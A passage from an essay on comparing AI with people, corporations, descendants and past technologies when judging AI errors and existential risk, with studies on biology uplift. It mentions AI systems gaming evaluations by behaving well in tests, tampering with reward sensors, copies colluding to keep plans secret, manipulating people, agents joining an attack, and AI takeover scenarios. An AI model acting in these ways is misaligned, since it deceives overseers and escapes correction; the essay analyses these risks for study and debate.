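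Next, an evaluator should judge the AI's record before looking at the human figures, writing down what the errors were, how often they happened, whom they hurt and whether that is acceptable. Ideally, a separate group judges the human record in the same way, so that neither judgement influences the other. The evaluator can revise her judgement after seeing the comparison, as long as the original stays on file and she can name the fact that changed her mind. That fact could be that clerks make the same error four times as often, but a general feeling that nobody is perfect is not enough.

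The full comparison is then worth running in both orders, with half of the assessors considering the AI first and half the human. If the verdict depends on the order, it is too fragile to rely on. Agreement between the orders is only mildly reassuring, because both orders favoured the AI in Stoeckel's survey, so the verdicts should also be checked against the separate judgements.

The people who rate the errors shouldn't know who made them. Inc. Russia reports on a study by Emma Wiles of Boston University and Boston Consulting Group in which managers checked documents much less carefully if they believed an AI agent had written them. They missed errors that managers caught in identical documents credited to a person. An evaluator with the same habit would undercount the AI's errors even without sympathy for it.

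To hide the source, the council could mix a hundred decisions by clerks with a hundred by the program, put them all in the same format, and remove names, times and reference numbers. The raters would mark each decision as right or wrong and say how serious any error is. Afterwards, they would guess who made each decision. If they are right about half the time, the disguise worked. If they are right nine times out of ten, their ratings may still be biased, because details such as invented court cases could have revealed which decisions the program made.

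Using a language model as the rater doesn't solve the problem. Inc. Russia mentions a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which large language models systematically rated human-written texts lower.

When there is only one accident, an investigator has no other cases to mix it with. She can instead give raters an account that refers only to "the driver" and ask whether 17 mph was a careful speed past a queue of cars outside a school. She could also tell half the raters that the driver was a person and the other half that it was a computer. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the label caused the difference, since everything else is the same.

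Blind rating works for judging whether something was an error and how much harm it did. It doesn't work for blame, which depends partly on motive, because a rater who doesn't know whether a clerk was involved can't consider whether the clerk acted out of spite. Raters should therefore settle the size of the harm before they learn who caused it, and then assign blame.

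## Applying the test to arguments about AI catastrophe

Error rates and blind raters are no help with a disaster that has never happened, so people who disagree about whether AI could kill everyone, or take control of the future away from humanity, have to rely mostly on arguments. They can still use a version of the substitution test by replacing "AI" throughout an argument with "corporations" or "our grandchildren", for example, and checking whether the conclusion still looks right.

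Suppose a councillor argues that the program will ruin the council because it hands out public money, nobody can check all its decisions, and anything that hands out public money unchecked will ruin the council. These premises seem just as true of clerks, but councils have employed clerks for generations and very few have gone bankrupt because of it. If the argument is valid, meaning that true premises would guarantee the conclusion, at least one premise must be false of clerks.

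If that premise is also false of the program, the argument fails. But it may be true of the program and false of clerks because the two differ in some way, such as how many payments each can make in an hour. The councillor can then keep the conclusion, but has to add the difference to the argument and show that it matters. So the swap can show that the argument is incomplete, but not that the program is safe.

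### Grace's corporations

The best-known swap of this kind comes from the researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). She sets out what she takes to be the usual argument for expecting a catastrophe, which goes roughly like this:

1. AI that is more capable than any person will probably pursue goals.
2. Those goals will probably be so bad that achieving them would leave a future about as worthless as an empty universe.
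3. AI with such goals could take control from people, either quickly or by slowly gaining power.

She then rewrites it with corporations in place of AI.

Corporations pursue goals for some of the same reasons that AI might. Investors want firms that go after profit, just as customers want software that gets things done. Inconsistency is also expensive. A firm that sells a building for £1 million and buys it back for £1.1 million has a reason to make its preferences consistent, and some researchers expect AI to become more consistent for the same reason. Grace admits that a few parts of the argument don't apply to corporations, such as the idea that machine learning may produce goals by accident, but she doesn't think the argument depends on them.

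However, corporations don't pursue their goals by every available means. A perfectly consistent maximiser would have a use for almost any resource it could seize, whereas a supermarket chain that wants more sales never considers most of the ways to get them. Grace thinks useful AI might be similar, pursuing a goal in ordinary circumstances without taking every opportunity to advance it. If so, AI will pursue goals, but not in the relentless way that would make most goals deadly.

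The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to have terrible goals also apply to corporations. Nobody can write down everything people value, in a company charter or in code, and managers may ignore the charter and chase bonuses anyway. Grace gives maximising a company's revenue as an example of a goal that is useful for a while and then disastrous, and many companies already try to do something close to that. Yet most people are glad that corporations exist, because corporations' goals overlap enough with everyone else's.

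Grace suspects that the gap between AI's values and ours may be small too, since programs that learn to draw faces from examples hardly ever leave out the nose. Her critics reply that the danger is a goal that fits ordinary cases but goes badly wrong in a few. If developers reward an AI whenever their sensors report good results, it can earn the reward by tampering with the sensors. Corporations have done similar things. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that cut emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road, until outside researchers measured the exhaust on real journeys. Society can apparently survive goals of this sort as long as someone can measure the results independently.

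The remaining question is whether AI would have the power to take over. A corporation with 100,000 employees can do far more thinking than any individual, and corporations do seek power, but none has come close to ruling the world. Grace suggests that this may be because corporations consist of people, who can rein them in, or because corporations aren't clever or coherent enough. If one of these explanations is right, she argues, anyone making the original argument has to mention it and explain why AI would be different. Corporations are already more capable than any single person, so that alone can't be enough to take over.

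The swap works only if the conclusion is false of corporations, and their record is weaker evidence of that than it looks. Large trading companies have existed for about 400 years without destroying humanity. Dividing three by the number of trouble-free years, the shortcut used earlier for error rates, gives an upper limit on the risk of about 0.75 per cent a year. If the risk stayed constant at that limit, the chance of catastrophe over the next century would be 53 per cent (1 − 0.9925¹⁰⁰). The record is also biased, because nobody would have survived a catastrophe to record it. We are confident that corporations won't end the world mostly because we know how they work and who can stop them, and we know much less about either for future AI.

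### Governments, staff and copies

Some critics think Grace chose the wrong organisations. The most powerful ones are governments, which have armies and, in some cases, nuclear weapons. They have come close to using those weapons by mistake or in a crisis, and some have killed millions of their own citizens. If we put governments into the argument, its conclusion is much harder to dismiss, although no government has ever ruled everybody and none has lasted forever. Corporations also have a milder record partly because governments restrain them, for example by not letting them own nuclear weapons. AI that could defy governments would not be restrained in this way.

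*What’s the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?*, an online discussion among people who worry about such risks, suggests some reasons why neither kind of organisation has taken over. Both kinds need people and so have no reason to get rid of them, both are full of factions that fail to coordinate, and both have rivals of similar strength. A director who wants something monstrous done needs accountants, drivers and guards, any of whom may refuse, talk to a journalist or quietly do the job badly.

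Suppose a secret plan needs 100 people, and each has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the plan stays secret only 13 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). If 100 copies of one AI model do the work instead and always decide alike, it stays secret 98 per cent of the time. The figure for real copies would probably fall in between, because they would see different things and might reach different conclusions. But Grace's comparison is misleading if AI copies are much more likely than employees to decide alike.

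### Hanson's descendants

The economist Robin Hanson applies the case for fearing AI to future people. In Quillette (2023), he argued that human-level AIs would be "literally our descendants" rather than competing aliens, and that fighting them for being strange would be a mistake. Human values have changed enormously over the centuries and will keep changing. If powerful successors with unfamiliar values should alarm us, then so should our own great-great-grandchildren, but hardly anyone is alarmed about them.

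In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds two claims in Hanson's argument. One is that AI will be less alien than people fear, because companies will design it to do human jobs, and laws and incentives will restrain it as they restrain us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't argued enough for this claim. A system could do a human job well without having human values, and laws against murder and theft might not hold if AI controlled most of the power to enforce them.

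The other claim is that future humans will be *more* alien than people expect. Carlsmith doubts this but grants it to see what follows. If our descendants will build a world that we would find worthless even after careful thought, we have reason to worry about them too. The swap then gives us a second thing to worry about without making the conclusion false.

Hanson could avoid this if values changed mainly because people found better reasons. Aristotle defended slavery, but if someone could have persuaded him that it was wrong, he would have been glad that later generations abolished it. But Hanson thinks competition, chance and economic change have caused most of the shift, so he can't assume that we would approve of the result. Carlsmith is uneasy about his own reply too, because it seems to justify controlling what future people value.

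A simpler reply is that grandchildren very rarely kill their grandparents, even when their views differ. Children start out helpless, spend about twenty years among adults who can correct them, and usually take over as the older generation retires and dies. AI could become powerful while the people who built it are still alive, and wanting to survive that isn't prejudice against strangers. Hanson's comparison is therefore more convincing about values in the distant future than about violence in the next few decades.

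### When every disaster counts as human failure

Another argument keeps the AI and replaces the people around it. Would there still be a catastrophe if wise and careful people had designed, used and regulated the system? Many commentators suspect not, and conclude that we should work on human failings instead of worrying about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Argument from Human Frailty and set it out in steps, which in simpler words are:

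1. AI poses an existential risk only where human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, we can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So we can reduce the risk in that way.
4. We have good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If we can reduce the risk in that way and have other reasons to do it, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.
6. So there is little need to spend much on them.

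Frailty here includes forgetfulness, bias, greed and recklessness, along with the failings of whole organisations.

Swoboda and colleagues test the opening premise with a case in which several research groups work separately and make discoveries that become dangerous in combination, though nobody in particular has been foolish. A defender can answer that combining the discoveries without enough thought, or failing to talk to one another, is also a human frailty, but then any harm from any technology is a human failure if we trace the decisions back far enough. The premise would be true whatever AI is like, so we learn nothing about AI from it. Calling an invented court case "a wrong citation" is too broad in the same way.

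To make the argument useful again, its defender has to say which frailties matter, and that may require studying the scenarios that, according to the argument, we should neglect. Careless people are to blame for many bridge collapses, but engineers still have to study metal fatigue to prevent more of them.

It is also doubtful that we can reduce the frailties enough. Swoboda and colleagues point out that leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about AI risk that some of them must be fundamentally wrong. Reason advised building defences against people's mistakes. This is easier when the same accidents recur, but if a superintelligent AI turned against us, we would probably get only one chance to respond correctly.

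### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with earlier inventions. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a "normal technology", by which they mean something like electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic measures. (They leave out military AI.)

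Narayanan and Kapoor stress the gap between inventing a technology and putting it to use. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners rearranged buildings and jobs around it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because organisations want to see a system succeed at minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. They think this answers the story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up the world's resources to do it, because nobody would put an AI in charge of a factory if it robbed a shop when sent out for paperclips.

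Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is a mistake to compare AI with unaided humans. Modern people are more powerful than their distant ancestors because of their tools, not their brains, so AI should be compared with people who use it. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. On this view, controlling AI is largely a matter of familiar engineering, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs.

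Critics answer that electricity and other earlier inventions helped people carry out their plans, while AI can also do the planning. We can learn a lot about offices and factories from slow adoption, but little about what AI could do once they have adopted it. Early tests would catch the shop-robbing robot only if it behaved in them as it would later. A system that recognised a test might behave well until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle with AI's help. In the Anthropic incidents, Claude Mythos 5 did reason about whether its situation was real, but it reached the wrong conclusion.

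Comparing AI with "people with AI" has another problem. Any improvement in AI also improves the performance of the people using it, so AI alone can outperform them only if they make it worse. In chess, a strong player with a computer could once beat the best computer alone, but by about 2013 the player no longer added anything.

On the other hand, the claim that "AI is different" can also become impossible to test. If someone answers every precedent by imagining an AI clever enough to get round it, no evidence from the history of corporations, governments or electricity could count against their claim. They should name the difference and say what we would expect to observe if it didn't exist. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the risk might be zero and research could find out. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per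 cent chance of hitting the Earth until they took better measurements. The future of AI depends on human choices as well as physics, so research probably can't settle the question as neatly, but it can test some of the claimed differences.

### Evidence on the differences

| In place of AI | Difference that matters most | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations and governments | Whether AI needs people, and whether its copies act together | How much AI can finish without help, and how often copies report each other |
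| Our descendants | How quickly AI gains power | How long people have to notice and correct bad behaviour |
| Electricity and the internet | Whether AI can outperform people who use it | Whether adding a person still improves the result |

AI still needs people to supply its chips and electricity and to do most physical work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the physical world slows AI's progress. AI's dependence on people is less reassuring about takeover, because an AI may be able to get their help without their informed consent. Corporations get strangers to work for them by paying wages, and an AI with money could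 do the same. Swoboda and colleagues add that a superintelligence might manipulate people into giving it what it needs, so the safest time to intervene is before anyone builds one.

The evidence on whether copies of a model act together is mixed. Most of the agents in OpenAI's test joined the Hugging Face attack, but hundreds didn't. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, one reader argues that AIs won't automatically unite. Clever people could perhaps overpower everyone else if they united, but they don't think of themselves as a team. An AI whose job is to catch deception might report the others. Another reader replies that AIs with separate aims could still be just as bad for us if none of them cared about people. Developers can test part of the question by asking one copy of a model to monitor another and counting how often it fails to report wrongdoing.

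Grace points out that AI helping to improve AI need not lead to explosive progress, since technology has always helped to improve technology. It depends on how quickly each improvement leads to the next. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has reportedly written about 90 per cent of its own code, so AI already does much of one job in AI development. But if programming took half the time needed to produce a new model, making programming instantaneous would only double the pace. The share of code that AI writes therefore matters less than how long the remaining steps take.

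Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Researchers can check both predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, language models already forecast better than the median member of the public but are still about 20 per cent behind the best human forecasters. The institute projects that they will match the best forecasters by mid-2027. That would not refute the prediction, but a clear lead soon afterwards would. On persuasion, GPT-4 beat human opponents in most one-to-one debates in a 2025 experiment when it had personal details about its audience. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI can persuade them to act against their own interests.

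*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about whether people with AI do better than AI alone. In the study, people with little biology experience tried to solve difficult problems at a computer. Models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them. The novices seem to have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. This counts against "people with AI" as the stronger side, at least when the people are beginners. A fairer test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view would use trained biologists.

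### Misuse and the same person without AI

The disputes so far are about AI acting on its own, but AI could also help somebody who wants to cause a catastrophe. To measure how much it helps, we should compare what that person could do with AI and what they could do without it, when they would still have books, search engines and videos. Researchers call the difference *uplift*. Some experts may well have the skills to make a biological weapon without AI, but we can't tell from that whether AI has made an attack more likely.

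A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One of the researchers explains in a post for METR (2026) that AI had begun to beat experts on written biology tests, but nobody knew whether it would help a beginner do laboratory work.

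Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the novices attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before being assigned to a group. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

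Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). The AI group was 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

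The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In growing cells, the most successful of the three core tasks, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the internet group. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Even without raising the success rate, AI could increase the danger by encouraging more people to try.

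The novices' opinions were a poor guide to any of this. Over the weeks, those with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

The uplift was much larger on computer tasks in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval, 2.63 to 6.87), although just 57 people took part. Most participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. The two studies are compatible, because answering a question about an experiment is much easier than carrying one out. But an estimate of the danger based on the computer tasks alone would probably be too high.

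Neither study shows what AI does for trained biologists, who are closer to being able to cause harm and better able to spot bad advice. Measuring that would require comparing trained biologists with and without AI. The laboratory trial also supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Narayanan and Kapoor think suppliers are a better place to stop misuse than the model, because the purpose of a request to a model is often unclear, while a supplier can screen every order whether or not the customer used AI.

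Both studies used models from mid-2025 that are now well out of date. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models, working alone, score 55 to 61 per cent on a difficult virology test, compared with an average of 22 per cent for leading experts. It also quotes Joe Torres, one of the laboratory trial's authors, as saying that the models in the trial often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

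That matters because many people had blamed the poor results on a lack of practical skill, which no chatbot can easily teach. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so part of what held the novices back may already be gone. But they were reanalysing the old trial, and nobody seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. By the formula used earlier to compare two error rates, such a trial would need about 320 novices in each group to detect a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.
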